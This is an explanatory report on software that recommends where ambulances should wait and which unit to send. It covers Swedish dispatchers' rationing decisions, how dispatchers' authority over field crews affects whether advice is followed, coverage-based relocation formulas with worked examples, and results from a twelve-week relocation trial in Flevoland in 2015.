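# Decision-support tools for emergency dispatchers: how computer recommendations affect authority and trust

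## How a dispatch centre places its crews and who can give orders

Emergency dispatch staff take calls for help and send ambulances, police cars or fire engines. They work in a control room, where they follow the vehicles on screens and speak to the crews by radio or telephone. The dispatcher assigns units to incidents and moves idle units around. Most dispatchers use software that shows which vehicles are free and where they are. Some software also recommends actions, such as sending a particular ambulance or parking another at the edge of town until it is needed. The dispatcher may refuse these recommendations. Whether such a tool helps depends partly on the calculation and partly on the dispatchers who see the recommendation and the field crews who have to carry it out.

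### From the call to the crew

When someone in Sweden dials 112 for an ambulance, a call-taker confirms the address and asks a structured set of questions, and the answers determine the case's priority level. *Stewarding scarce response capacity* (Hill, Lederman and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels used in Sweden. Priority 1A is for immediately life-threatening conditions and 1B is for other conditions that are or may be life-threatening; both require an immediate response. Priority 2A cases are urgent and need an ambulance promptly, but normally without lights and sirens. For 2B cases, the dispatcher can give more weight to how many ambulances are free and where they are. Priority 3 cases can wait, and some regions have a fourth level for routine patient transport.

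The case then passes to a dispatcher. Sweden handles 112 calls nationally and dispatches ambulances locally, so the call-taker and the dispatcher may be in different cities. The dispatcher decides whether an ambulance leaves at once and, if so, which one. Operations researchers call this the ambulance selection problem. In *Management and Visualization Tools for Emergency Medical Services*, Guigues, Nascimento and colleagues (2024) note that the most popular rule in the research literature, and the simplest, is to send the available ambulance with the shortest forecast travel time. But the nearest ambulance may be the wrong one, because some carry only basic life support while others carry a paramedic or a physician.

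The crew takes over at the address and decides on treatment. The job may end in the man's hallway or at a hospital, where the crew hands him over and cleans the vehicle. Somebody then has to decide whether the ambulance goes to a patient in the queue, and which one, or to a station to wait. Guigues and colleagues call this the ambulance reassignment problem and report that fewer researchers have worked on it. A common answer in the literature is to give every ambulance a home station and send it back there.

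Services judge themselves largely on response time, which is usually the time from the call to the arrival of the first crew. Many set a response-time target, the maximum time this should take.

Dispatch centres differ in how they divide the work of questioning callers and choosing ambulances. In the process that Guigues and colleagues describe, one person does both. Where a centre splits the two jobs, it matters whose screen shows the computer's advice.

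### Why idle ambulances move

Sending an ambulance to the collapsed man leaves fewer ambulances available for other calls in the area it was covering. The usual measure of this effect is lost coverage. Coverage is the share of expected calls that an available unit could reach within the response-time target. Dispatchers restore coverage by moving an idle unit to another waiting place, which is called relocation.

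An invented example shows the drawbacks of moving an ambulance to improve coverage. Two towns lie forty minutes apart, each with one ambulance, and the target response time is fifteen minutes. The northern town produces 60% of calls and the southern town 40%. When the northern ambulance goes out on a job, coverage drops from 100% to 40%. If the dispatcher brings the southern ambulance north, coverage rises to 60%, but until it returns, anyone who has a cardiac arrest in the southern town waits forty minutes. The ambulance also covers neither town between the fifteenth and twenty-fifth minutes of the drive, because it is more than fifteen minutes from both. If the northern crew finishes early, the trip was unnecessary.

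If the towns had been twenty minutes apart, the dispatcher could have restored coverage to 100% by parking the one free ambulance halfway, ten minutes from each. But a patient living round the corner from the southern station would then have waited ten minutes instead of two. The coverage figure does not reflect this difference because it counts only whether a crew arrives within the target time. A move can therefore improve coverage and still leave one district worse off than before.

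A dispatcher can do this in her head for two towns but not for dozens of waiting places, where software can help by computing coverage from forecasts of demand and the chance that each ambulance is already busy.

### How Swedish dispatchers ration ambulances

In May 2025, Hill and colleagues interviewed 13 dispatchers by video about how they make such choices when ambulances run short. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. The eight women and five men had all volunteered, had at least a year in the job, and worked in the same national system, run by the provider SOS Alarm. The interviews are good evidence of how dispatchers reason, or at least of how they describe their reasoning. They can't show how often dispatchers make each choice, or how much two dispatchers looking at the same map would differ.

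Dispatchers consider urgency first, but it leaves some decisions open, mostly about calls just below the top priority. One dispatcher described a 2A case as "a priority 1 without blue lights", and more stressful when several of them are waiting. These patients need an ambulance soon, but the ambulances are out on 1A and 1B calls. The dispatcher then looks for signs that one of the waiting patients is getting worse, and weighs them against the nominal time targets.

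The choice is harder when the available ambulance is far away. Another dispatcher described choosing between an ambulance thirty minutes away and a nearby unit that will soon be free. If the nearby crew hands over its current patient in ten minutes and then drives for five, waiting for it gets help to the new patient fifteen minutes sooner and keeps the other ambulance in its own district. If the handover takes too long, help arrives later than the distant ambulance would have. Dispatchers told Hill and colleagues that such overruns disrupted their plans and could delay other calls in the queue.

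The need to maintain coverage competes with the urgency of current calls. To protect coverage, dispatchers sometimes deliberately let lower-priority patients wait beyond the target time, keeping an ambulance free for a possible emergency. Some also relocate an ambulance by giving it a planned assignment that takes it towards a thinly covered area, on the understanding that it will break off if a more serious call comes in.

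Healthcare cases below priority 1 wait in an electronic queue that some staff call the *väntrum*, or waiting room. Dispatchers check it repeatedly, and nurses or medical advisors help them reassess patients, because a priority level may no longer be right an hour later. Hill and colleagues regard this follow-up as a safety measure in its own right and want services to staff it properly. One dispatcher said of the worst moments, "I have nothing to send." Hill and colleagues also want explicit guidance on coverage trade-offs, which they think could make decisions more consistent and ease the distress of the people who make them.

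The dispatchers were fairly positive about automation. They valued its speed and relied on live status displays to predict when units would come free. They had reservations about automatic dispatch for psychiatric cases, suicide and assault, where somebody may need to listen before a unit leaves. "It's not good that it goes out automatically directly," one of them said. Hill and colleagues derive from this a principle of "selective automation", in which most calls are handled with fast automated functions but those where nuance matters can be passed to a person. Because the complaint is about sending units without human review while the caller is still explaining what has happened, it is weak evidence against software that suggests where to park an idle ambulance.

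### Four kinds of computer advice

People make that stretch easily, because "decision support" covers advice of very different sorts.

Relocation advice on where an idle unit should wait is based on forecasts of future calls. A bad recommendation may look harmless on the day, because most of the time no call comes from the district left uncovered. The dispatcher usually has a few minutes to consider the advice.

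Assignment advice recommends which unit to send to an incident that has already happened. It depends on travel times and crew skills, and the dispatcher has very little time to question it.

Advice about which waiting patient comes first relies on clinical information. This information goes out of date while the patient waits, so a ranking is only as reliable as the last reassessment.

A warning about what may be wrong with the caller or the patient, such as possible cardiac arrest, goes to the call-taker during the call. Hospital records can later show whether the warning was correct, but it is rarely possible to tell whether a crew was waiting in the right place.

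Evidence about one kind of tool, or objections to it, do not necessarily apply to another. A trial in which relocation advice shortened response times would not show whether call-takers heed an alert. FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and that the city's fire department began using AI on live medical calls in 2023 without addressing the warning. Accent matters a great deal in software that processes speech but plays no part in calculating where an ambulance should wait. That calculation can still be unfair if it leaves the same quiet districts uncovered night after night.

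### How common AI is in control rooms

Much of the AI now entering control rooms gives none of these four kinds of advice. *Survey* (Carey, 2026), published by the trade outlet EMS1 on 3 December 2026, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on the answers of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure combines centres that use AI in daily work, centres that are trying it out, and centres that may have done no more than watch some demonstrations. The share with AI in regular use is therefore below 42%, possibly a long way below.

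SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) appeared a day later. It covers research by APCO International, an association of public-safety communications staff, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to 911 centres. The two reports probably describe the same survey, since both list transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating as the priorities for AI. If so, the higher figure presumably includes centres that are only "exploring" AI. All three priorities concern the conversation with the caller, not choosing or placing a unit.

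An older set of figures separates use from trial. According to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, one in four of the respondents who had already introduced AI used it for real-time transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated call triage or virtual assistants. The article also gives a figure of 42%, but for respondents who were not yet using AI and were interested in it. These figures seem to come from the 2025 "Pulse of 9-1-1" survey, which NENA's *ICYMI* (2025) describes as a joint project of NENA, an association of 911 professionals, and Carbyne, another supplier. Companies with a commercial interest were thus involved in both surveys, which is a reason to treat the word "exploring" with some caution.

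The figure is lower in a survey that counted people rather than centres. In PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026), 22.8% of 1,975 respondents said they had used AI to support operations, but they included police, prison and fire staff as well as control-room workers. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes one centre, Hamilton County 911 in Tennessee, that uses software to pick out keywords in a call and alert a supervisor, who can then follow the call live. None of these figures shows how many centres use software to place or choose their units. Surveys about AI may miss some of that software, because users may not consider a program that works out the best places for units to wait to be AI.

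### Authority without rank

A recommendation to move an ambulance takes effect only when a dispatcher turns it into an instruction to the crew, whom she does not manage. In Sweden she may not even share an employer with them, because SOS Alarm runs the dispatch centres while public and private ambulance services provide the crews. She has functional authority, the right to direct others on a specific task without being their superior. She can send a crew to an address or a waiting place, but she has no say in their pay or promotion, and the crew decides how to treat the patient. A 911 dispatcher who directs police officers is in much the same position.

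Functional authority comes with the post. Whether crews respect the person who holds it is another matter, and here three words need keeping apart.

Status is the general esteem that an occupation or a person enjoys compared with others. A dispatcher has a certain status before she says anything on the radio. Paramedics have clinical training and see the patient, while the dispatchers Hill and colleagues interviewed came from healthcare, rescue services and unrelated service jobs, so a crew may well hold its own occupation in higher esteem.

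Standing is narrower and more personal. It is the extent to which field crews regard a particular dispatcher as competent, fair and worth obeying. A dispatcher gains or loses standing over many shifts, and is likely to lose it by sending the same crew out on every late job.

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone or something without checking, when a mistake would harm you. A crew can trust a dispatcher, and a dispatcher can trust a program, but either can happen without the other. Crews may think highly of a dispatcher but distrust the software whose recommendations she reads out. They may also obey someone they have little regard for, only because refusing would mean explaining themselves to a manager.

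Even where dispatchers clearly have the right to give orders, they also negotiate with crews. Those in the Swedish study described negotiating over breaks, shift changes and how work was shared out while patients were waiting. Crews are likely to bargain over relocations too, because relocating means leaving a warm station for what may be only a forecast emergency. Refusing an emergency assignment would be much harder to justify, because a patient already needs help.

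A recommendation about a unit therefore takes effect only if the dispatcher accepts it and the crew carries it out. Dispatcher compliance is the share of recommendations that dispatchers pass on as instructions, and crew compliance is the share of those instructions that crews carry out as given. The share of recommended moves that happen is the product of the two. If dispatchers pass on 80% of the recommended moves and crews carry out 80% of those, only 64% happen, so even a tool that performed excellently in simulation would lose over a third of its recommendations before anyone could measure its effect on patients.

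A manager who sees only that ambulances are not where the software recommended cannot tell whether dispatchers overrode the recommendation or crews were slow to move. The two problems have different remedies. Dispatchers who override the software may know about a closed road or a crew at the end of its shift, in which case the software needs better data. Crews who are slow to move may need their breaks protected.

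The links also affect each other. A dispatcher who expects an argument over the radio may override a sound recommendation to avoid it, and the override will then appear in the log as a problem with dispatchers, although it began with the crews. If she passes on every recommendation, including moves that any driver can see are pointless, crews may start to question her good instructions too. On the other hand, a shared tool could make instructions depend less on who is on shift, and a crew that has long suspected favouritism might accept a computed move more easily than one the dispatcher chose herself.

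## Calculating where the next ambulance should wait

Two dispatchers looking at the same map may choose different places for a free ambulance to wait. One might prefer to keep two crews near the hospital, while the other remembers a bad night in an outlying village and always leaves a unit there. A villager's chance of a quick response then depends partly on which dispatcher is on duty.

Written rules often leave dispatchers plenty of room to decide where ambulances should wait. In the Dutch region of Flevoland, dispatchers used to work from a table that gave waiting places for the first five of the 13 ambulances available during the day, and they placed the other eight as they saw fit. In *Ambulance Dispatch Center Pilots Proactive Relocation Policies to Enhance Effectiveness*, Van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues (2018) write that the software that replaced the table made the relocation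 decision "not dispatcher dependent". That is plausible, but they did not measure how much dispatchers' decisions had differed beforehand.

### Measuring the differences between dispatchers

Records of past shifts are a poor guide because no two dispatchers face the same calls. In a Norwegian study of helicopter physicians, *Introducing an on-site Helicopter Emergency Medical Service (HEMS) physician*, the share of missions that individual physicians turned down as medically unnecessary ranged from 2% to 20%, and from 10% to 45% when they sat in the control room. Some of that variation surely reflects the physicians themselves, but some may reflect which days each was on duty.

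In a fair test, researchers would take a real moment from the log, with the position and status of every ambulance, the waiting patients and the time of day, and show it to several dispatchers separately. Each dispatcher would say which ambulance to move, if any, and where. Suppose that three of five dispatchers send the free ambulance to base A and two send it to base C. Four of the ten possible pairs of dispatchers agree, so agreement is 40%. That is not much higher than chance, because people choosing at random among three bases would agree about a third of the time.

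The test would be more useful if the researchers showed each dispatcher the same map again some weeks later. Otherwise, they could mistake a dispatcher's own inconsistency for a difference between colleagues. They should also calculate how much each choice reduces coverage, because disagreement over bases A and C matters little if the two are almost equally good.

No published study appears to have run this test for relocation, and the nearest work concerns other decisions. A Danish survey, *How does the different pre-hospital healthcare workers dispatch ambulances*, gave 116 staff the same three written cases and found no significant difference in how the professional groups would dispatch ambulances. Only ten respondents came from the control-room group. The survey also compared groups rather than individuals, so two paramedics could have disagreed completely even though paramedics as a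 whole matched the ambulance technicians.

There is slightly better evidence that experts differ when they rank patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews a study that compared a language model's choices with those of a panel of paramedics in written scenarios. The model agreed with the paramedics in 76.5% of all decisions and in 93.8% of those where the panel was unanimous, so the paramedics must have disagreed with each other on some. None of the 18 studies in the review dealt with where idle ambulances should wait.

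For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed dispatchers at the Welsh critical care hub, where a clinician and an allocator monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send a specialist team to about 15 incidents. One aim was to learn whether an algorithm could "reduce variability in practice and outcomes". Observation is a good way to see how a pair of colleagues reaches a decision, but it can't show what a different pair would have done with the same calls.

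Dispatchers probably place ambulances inconsistently, though this claim is based mostly on the freedom they have and on evidence from related tasks. How much the inconsistency reduces coverage is unknown.

### Look-up tables

The simplest way to make placement more uniform is a look-up table, which researchers also call a compliance table. Each row lists where ambulances should wait when a given number are free. The dispatcher counts the free ambulances, finds the row for that number and moves ambulances until their positions match it.

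In *Improving ambulance coverage in a mixed urban-rural region in Norway* (2019), van den Berg, Fiskerstrand and colleagues calculated what amounts to such a table for Vestfold, a county south-west of Oslo with five ambulance bases. For a quiet period, Tønsberg, Sandefjord, Larvik and Horten each get one of the first four ambulances. The next three give Tønsberg, Sandefjord and Larvik a second ambulance each. Holmestrand, the northernmost base, gets none until the eighth.

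A table like this is easy to check and needs no real-time computing, but it doesn't specify how to move ambulances from one row's arrangement to the next. When an eighth ambulance becomes free in Larvik, the table shows that Holmestrand should have one, but someone must still decide whether that crew drives the length of the county or four crews each shift one base north. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2015), in *An Efficient Heuristic for Real-Time Ambulance Redeployment*, point out that the published methods usually leave this step to the dispatcher, and that doing it badly can undo the benefit of a good table. They add that following a table takes a lot of driving. In a busy region, the number of free ambulances also changes so fast that their positions don't match the table most of the time.

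### The coverage rule

Jagtenberg and her colleagues proposed a rule that calculates a destination each time an ambulance becomes free, instead of using the table. They named it dynamic MEXCLP, after Daskin's 1983 model for planning base locations, the maximum expected covering location problem.

The calculation divides the region into zones. For each zone, d is the share of all calls that come from it, and k is the number of free ambulances that could reach it within the response-time target. The busy fraction, q, is the share of time an ambulance is unavailable because it is on a job. A service can estimate q by dividing the average number of ambulances out on jobs by the number on duty. If an average of four are out and 13 are on duty, q is about 0.31.

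Suppose that each ambulance is busy with probability q, whatever the others are doing. Then all k are busy at once with probability q^k, and at least one is free with probability 1 − q^k. The zone's expected coverage is its share of calls times that probability:

d(1 − q^k)

With one ambulance fewer it would be d(1 − q^(k−1)). Subtracting the second from the first leaves the gain from the kth ambulance:

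d(1 − q)q^(k−1)

If d is a zone's demand and q is the probability that an ambulance is busy, the first ambulance in range of the zone is worth d(1 − q), and each additional one is worth q times as much as the one before. Backup is nearly worthless when q is low, because the first ambulance will usually be available, but valuable when q is high.

When a crew finishes a job and no patient is waiting, the software does the following:

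1. It lists where every other free ambulance is parked or heading. It ignores the busy ones.
2. For each base, it finds the zones that an ambulance starting there could reach within the target time, with sirens on.
3. For each of those zones it counts k, including the newly free ambulance as though it were already at that base, and calculates d(1 − q)q^(k−1).
4. It adds up these gains for each base and recommends the base with the largest sum.

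The calculation requires little computing. Jagtenberg and colleagues' model of the Utrecht region had 19 bases, 217 postcode areas and 19 ambulances, so each decision took fewer than 80,000 checks. They describe a rival method for Melbourne that needed 12 hours of preparatory computing, even after researchers had cut it from about a year.

The term q means slightly different things in the two models. In Daskin's planning model, it is the chance that a given ambulance in the fleet is out on a job. The live rule counts only ambulances that are free at that moment, so q is a stand-in for the chance that a given one will have left by the time the next patient needs it, which makes it less exact than it appears in the formula.

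But q can't be left out of the formula. Jagtenberg and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, equivalent to setting q to zero, that sends the freed ambulance wherever it would cover the most uncovered demand. This hardly improved on sending every crew back to a fixed home base, and with some settings it did worse, because the rule accounts only for the next call and not for the coverage left after it.

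With q at 0.3, the full rule cut late arrivals in the Utrecht simulation from 9.5% to 7.9%, with no extra vehicles. The simulation compared the rule with a well-chosen set of fixed home bases. It did not include a dispatcher moving ambulances by judgement, so it provides little evidence about whether the rule beats an experienced person.

### A quiet zone or a second ambulance in the busy one

In an invented example of how the formula works, zones A, B and C produce 50%, 30% and 20% of calls. Each zone has a base, and an ambulance waiting there can reach only that zone in time. One free ambulance is already waiting at A and another at B, and a third has just become free.

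| Busy fraction | Gain at A | Gain at B | Gain at C | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.105 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.140 | C |
| q = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.100 | A |

When each ambulance is busy 30% of the time (q = 0.3), the next one goes to quiet C, where it raises expected coverage by 14 percentage points. At q = 0.5, the ambulance already at A is away so often that a second one there raises coverage more, and C gets no ambulance. The two locations are equally good at q = 0.4, where A's share of demand times q (0.5 × 0.4) equals C's share (0.2).

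The same problem occurs in a real region, Vestfold. Van den Berg and colleagues used busy fractions of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5, the local averages for night, evening and day. With the existing bases, the model assigns Holmestrand the eighth ambulance at night, when 8 are working, the eleventh in the evening, when 10 are working, and the fifteenth by day, when 13 are working. Following the model would mean placing an ambulance in Holmestrand at night, when the fleet is smallest, but not in the evening or by day. A dispatcher who didn't know the reasoning could easily take that for a mistake.

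### The penalty heuristic

The Flevoland software could also run a second method, the penalty heuristic, which van Barneveld, Bhulai and van der Mei developed in *The effect of ambulance relocations on the performance of ambulance service providers* (2016). Van Buuren and colleagues explain that the method first decides where the ambulances should be and then how to move them there.

For each zone i, the software finds the ambulance that could arrive soonest and records its expected time, t_i. That ambulance may be one that is still handing over a patient at a hospital. The method allows ten minutes for a handover, so a crew that is six minutes into one and a five-minute drive away counts as nine minutes from the zone. A penalty function f turns each time into a score, and the software weights the score by the zone's share of calls, d_i. The sum over all zones is the region's "unpreparedness":

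sum of d_i × f(t_i)

The service chooses f. If f is 0 for any arrival within the target and 1 for any later one, the sum is the share of demand that no ambulance covers. If f rises steadily with time, a two-minute response scores better than a fourteen-minute one. The coverage rule treats the two as equal when the target is fifteen minutes. A service could also base f on the chance of survival.

The software then tries the permitted arrangements and keeps the one with the lowest unpreparedness. When an ambulance has just become free, the software tests each base as its destination. When one has just left for an emergency, the software tests moving a single ambulance from one base to another.

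In the second stage, the software looks for the set of ambulance moves that completes the new arrangement soonest, which means making the longest single drive as short as possible. For example, base C may need an ambulance when the spare one is at base A, thirty minutes away. If base B lies halfway between them and has its own ambulance, sending A's ambulance to B and B's to C at the same time takes only fifteen minutes, though two crews have to move instead of one.

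In the three-zone case, this method sends the third ambulance to C whatever the value of q, because only the nearest ambulance counts towards a zone's score and a second one at A adds nothing. Van Buuren and colleagues describe the same tendency on a real map, where the penalty heuristic puts more ambulances in rural areas, while the coverage rule keeps them near the cities until there are enough to spare. The two methods performed about equally well in live use.

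Choosing between the methods partly determines who should wait longer for an ambulance. At q = 0.5, one method leaves C empty and the other leaves A without backup, and a manager could defend either. Installing a tool fixes that choice for every shift, often without anyone in the control room having discussed it.

### What newer preparedness measures change

Both methods need a measure of how ready the region is for future calls, and researchers have proposed many. Andersson and Värbrand's 2007 measure divides a weight for each free ambulance near a zone by its travel time, adds up the results and divides the total by the zone's demand. Lee showed in 2011 that dispatching by this measure could turn out worse than sending the closest ambulance.

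Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026), in *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*, recount this history and propose a replacement. Their measure accounts for how the number of free ambulances at a station changes over time. They model each station as a Markov chain, which moves randomly between states at fixed rates. Each state specifies how many ambulances of each type are busy with each type of emergency. Calls of type c arrive at rate λ(c), and an ambulance of type a spends an average time of 1/μ(a,c) on each. If no suitable ambulance is free when a call of type c arrives, the model adds a penalty φ(c). Solving the chain gives the average penalty per hour for any set of ambulances at the station. If no patient is waiting, a newly free ambulance can then go to the station where it would reduce this average most.

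The main change is that q no longer has the same value for every ambulance. In the three-zone example, with one type of ambulance and one type of call, assume that calls from A arrive at half the rate at which a single crew could complete them, and calls from C at a fifth of that completion rate. An ambulance alone at A is then busy a third of the time, and one alone at C a sixth. A second ambulance at A takes over some of the first one's work, so both are busy at once only about 8% of the time, compared with 11% under the coverage formula with q fixed at a third.

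Guigues and colleagues tested the method in simulation with call records from Rio de Janeiro, against nine policies from earlier research. It usually had the lowest average cost, which combines response time with a penalty for sending the wrong type of ambulance, and its response times were among the best. It did less well with few ambulances. The model treats stations as independent, but stations in a short-staffed service constantly borrow from each other. The researchers say that lack of resources is then the main problem, which is fair, but dispatchers in short-staffed services also need the most help.

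None of the nine competing methods used dynamic MEXCLP or the penalty heuristic to place ambulances. One used the coverage formula, but only to choose which unit to send, and then returned each crew to its home station. The Rio results therefore do not show whether the newer measure places ambulances better than the two older rules.

Another practical drawback is the time needed to prepare the figures, which rose from under a second for six ambulances to about four days for sixteen, although each decision afterwards took milliseconds. For larger fleets, the method caps the number of ambulances considered at any one station.

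### When everyone shares the same mistake

Of the five dispatchers who saw the frozen map, three chose A and two chose C. A tool that assumes q is 0.3 always chooses C.

If q really is 0.3, the tool's choice adds 0.140 to expected coverage. The dispatchers' choices add an average of (3 × 0.105 + 2 × 0.140) / 5 = 0.119, about two percentage points less.

If q is really 0.5, the tool's choice adds only 0.100. The dispatchers' choices add 0.115 on average, because three of the five are now right, so the tool makes placement uniform but slightly worse.

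Agreement rises from 40% to 100% in both cases, so agreement alone can't show whether a service has gained anything. Removing variation helps only if the shared rule is good. When dispatchers disagree, their results average somewhere between those of their best and worst choices, but when they all follow one rule, every shift gets the full benefit or harm of that rule.

Such an error may also be harder to find once every dispatcher follows the tool. When dispatchers disagree about where the ambulance should wait, a manager can compare nights when it waited at A with nights when it waited at C. If they all send it to C because the tool recommends it, the manager has no more nights at A to compare.

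The three-zone case exaggerates the danger of a wrong q, since its zones don't overlap and it involves a single decision. In a dense region, several bases can reach the same street, and the rule can correct a poor choice when the next crew finishes a job. In the Utrecht simulation, Jagtenberg and colleagues varied q from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that performance was "very insensitive" to it. But Vestfold's daytime figure is 0.5, which is outside that range. For Norway's air ambulances, Røislien, van den Berg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of concurrency conflicts on optimal location of air ambulance bases*, judge the actual busy fractions too small to have much effect on where the bases should be. A service with busy crews and scattered towns has more reason to check its q.

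Other inputs can go wrong in the same way. The Flevoland tool and the Utrecht simulation both used the number of inhabitants to measure demand. Jagtenberg and colleagues thought this approximation safe enough, but Van den Berg and colleagues advise against it and used four years of recorded ambulance assignments instead. A motorway junction or an industrial estate may have almost no residents but many emergencies. In the three-zone case at q = 0.3, if C housed 20% of the people but produced less than 15% of the calls, while A still produced half, the tool would send the ambulance to the wrong place every time.

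Classifying a town as urban or rural can change where a model places ambulances. Norway's response-time target is 12 minutes in urban areas and 25 in rural ones. Official guidance counts a town as urban above 10,000 inhabitants, which made Holmestrand rural. It took people who knew the town to notice that this input was wrong. Local health staff considered 25 minutes there unacceptable, and the hospital trust already treated the town as urban. When van den Berg and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 7,000 and kept the mathematics the same, Holmestrand got the fifth ambulance at night, the seventh in the evening and the eleventh by day. With the number of crews actually on duty, that gives the town cover round the clock, compared with only at night under the official classification.

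### What the formula leaves out

The coverage rule treats a moving ambulance as if it had already reached its destination. The research team calls this teleportation and uses it because a destination stays relevant for longer than a position on the road. But a crew forty minutes from a town then counts as covering it as soon as the crew sets off. The formula also assumes that ambulances become busy independently of each other, even though a motorway pile-up can occupy every unit in a district at once.

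Crews appear in the formula only as a number, k. *The dynamic redeployment coverage location model* notes that moving crews to follow demand can tire them, so its method keeps down the number of moves as well as the number of ambulances. In *Real-time ambulance redeployment approach to improve service coverage*, Enayati, Mayorga and colleagues (2017) limit each crew's workload and try to share it fairly. The basic rule neither limits moves nor balances workload, so it could send the same crew to the edge of the region three times in one night if that crew happened to come free at the wrong moments.

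Jagtenberg and colleagues suggest a compromise for staff who are used to having a home base. The crew goes home unless another base would give better coverage by at least a set amount. In the three-zone case at q = 0.3, sending a crew based at A home would give 0.035 less coverage than sending it to C, so a service with a threshold of 0.05 would let it go home. Somebody has to choose that threshold, which determines how much coverage the service will give up for the crew's convenience.

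The Flevoland software also did not make sure that an ambulance would be back at its own base when its crew's shift ended. Nor did it account for Dutch rules that allow staff on a 24-hour shift to work for only 13 of those hours, and staff on a 16-hour shift for only 9, with the rest of the time spent resting at their home base. Dispatchers therefore had to keep track of shifts and working hours themselves and ignore some of the software's proposals.

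Research has been slow to fill these gaps. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* (Zahorka, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 modelling studies and found that where to put and move ambulances was the most common subject, while models that account for staff workload remained less prominent. Of the 109 studies that used data from real services, 23 reported any implementation, most often by giving the results to policymakers and practitioners. Models that are never used in a control room are not tested against practical limits such as the end of a crew's shift.

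Local knowledge is the hardest missing information to add to the software, because much of it is never entered in a database. A dispatcher may have heard on the radio that a bridge is closed, or may know that a hospital will soon request an ambulance for a patient transfer while the software still counts that ambulance as available.

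## Relocation tools in daily use: the Flevoland trial and what followed

In the autumn of 2015, dispatchers in Flevoland used a relocation tool for twelve weeks and had to follow its recommendations unless they knew something that was missing from its data. Van Buuren and colleagues ran the trial with GGD Flevoland, the public health service that provides the region's ambulances, and the service kept the tool afterwards. Few researchers have published results from relocation software in a working control room, so this trial is an important source of evidence.

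### An arrow on an extra screen

The team spent the first 35 weeks of 2015 installing the software and connecting it to the control room's systems. CityGIS, which makes navigation software for Dutch emergency services, supplied a live feed of every ambulance's position and status. Each workstation had an extra screen with a map of the region, according to Aris's 2017 article *Flevoland verkort aanrijtijd ambulances* in the Dutch IT magazine Computable.

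When the software found a worthwhile move, it drew an arrow on the map from an ambulance to a base. If the dispatcher entered that move, the arrow disappeared. If she entered a different one, the software added her move to the map and calculated a counterproposal.

Van Buuren and colleagues call the arrows suggestions and stress that the dispatcher had the final say, but the trial's rules left her less freedom than that implies. She could decline a move if, for example, a patient transport would soon need the ambulance or the crew's shift was about to end, but not merely because she preferred another base.

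The team tested the coverage rule and the penalty heuristic in turn. Each ran for three weeks, and then each ran for another three weeks in a revised form. The results leave out the weeks between stages, when the team was changing the software.

### Fitting the software to shifts and sleep

Neither method could be used in the control room as published. The original coverage rule assigns a destination to every crew that finishes a job. In Flevoland, each shift had a home base, and crews returned there unless a dispatcher told them otherwise. The researchers therefore made going home the default. The D1 shift, for instance, was based at Dronten, so if Dronten was also the best place for its crew to wait, no arrow appeared and the dispatcher didn't have to call them. The researchers expected dispatchers to accept the tool more readily if it fit the service's habits.

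Some night crews in rural areas are allowed to sleep between calls, and dispatchers may contact them only about an incident. The software therefore never moved a sleeping crew or sent another ambulance to a base where colleagues were asleep. When the sleeping period began, crews who had to stay awake left those bases, and the software worked out where they should go.

The coverage rule also had to run at times other than the end of a job. The team made both methods recalculate when a crew left for an emergency, at the start and end of a shift, when a dispatcher entered a move, and when the sleeping period began. When no crew had just become free, the software had to choose which ambulance to move. It removed each available ambulance from the map in turn, calculated where the rule would send it if it had just become free, and proposed the move that added the most coverage.

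Managers and dispatchers limited each chain of moves to two ambulances and required it to save at least ten minutes compared with one long drive. Two simultaneous twelve-minute drives could not replace a twenty-minute drive, for example, because they would save only eight minutes. The managers also restricted destinations to existing bases, so the tool never recommended sending a crew to wait in a car park, as dispatchers occasionally did.

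After six weeks the team corrected a fault in how the software treated ambulances outside the region. Both methods count an ambulance as already at its destination, so a crew that had just handed over a patient at a specialist hospital hours away could appear to be covering its home base. From the third stage on, the software ignored such an ambulance until it was within twenty minutes' drive of a base in Flevoland.

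These changes made the live tool rather different from the one in the simulations. Several reduced the coverage the software could achieve in theory so that crews and dispatchers would tolerate the moves it recommended.

### Twelve weeks of results

Dutch law requires ambulances to reach 95% of high-urgency calls within 15 minutes, counted from the moment someone in the control room answers the phone. The table shows the service's results against that target. The first row gives the average for three weeks in 2015 before the trial. The numbers of late arrivals are calculated from the published percentages and call volumes.

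| Period in 2015 | Method | High-urgency calls | Within 15 minutes | Late arrivals | Relocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | Look-up table and judgement | 579 | 94.4% | 32 | 422 |
| Weeks 36–38 | Coverage rule | 596 | 97.2% | 17 | 480 |
| Weeks 40–42 | Penalty heuristic | 619 | 97.3% | 17 | 353 |
| Weeks 44–46 | Coverage rule, revised | 668 | 96.0% | 27 | 360 |
| Weeks 48–50 | Penalty heuristic, revised | 682 | 96.8% | 22 | 328 |

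Over the twelve weeks, an ambulance arrived late at 83 of 2,565 high-urgency calls. At the earlier rate of 5.6%, about 144 would have been late, which is about 60 more, or five a week. If the autumn had been like the rest of the year, the service would have fallen just short of the legal target. GGD Flevoland finished 2015 at 95% on time, which it had never managed before.

In the first stage the tool increased the number of relocations by 14%, to about 23 a day. Crews complained that there were too many. After talking to managers, the researchers set a minimum benefit so that the software stopped proposing moves that would improve its score only slightly. In the next stage relocations fell by 26%, and there were still only 17 late arrivals.

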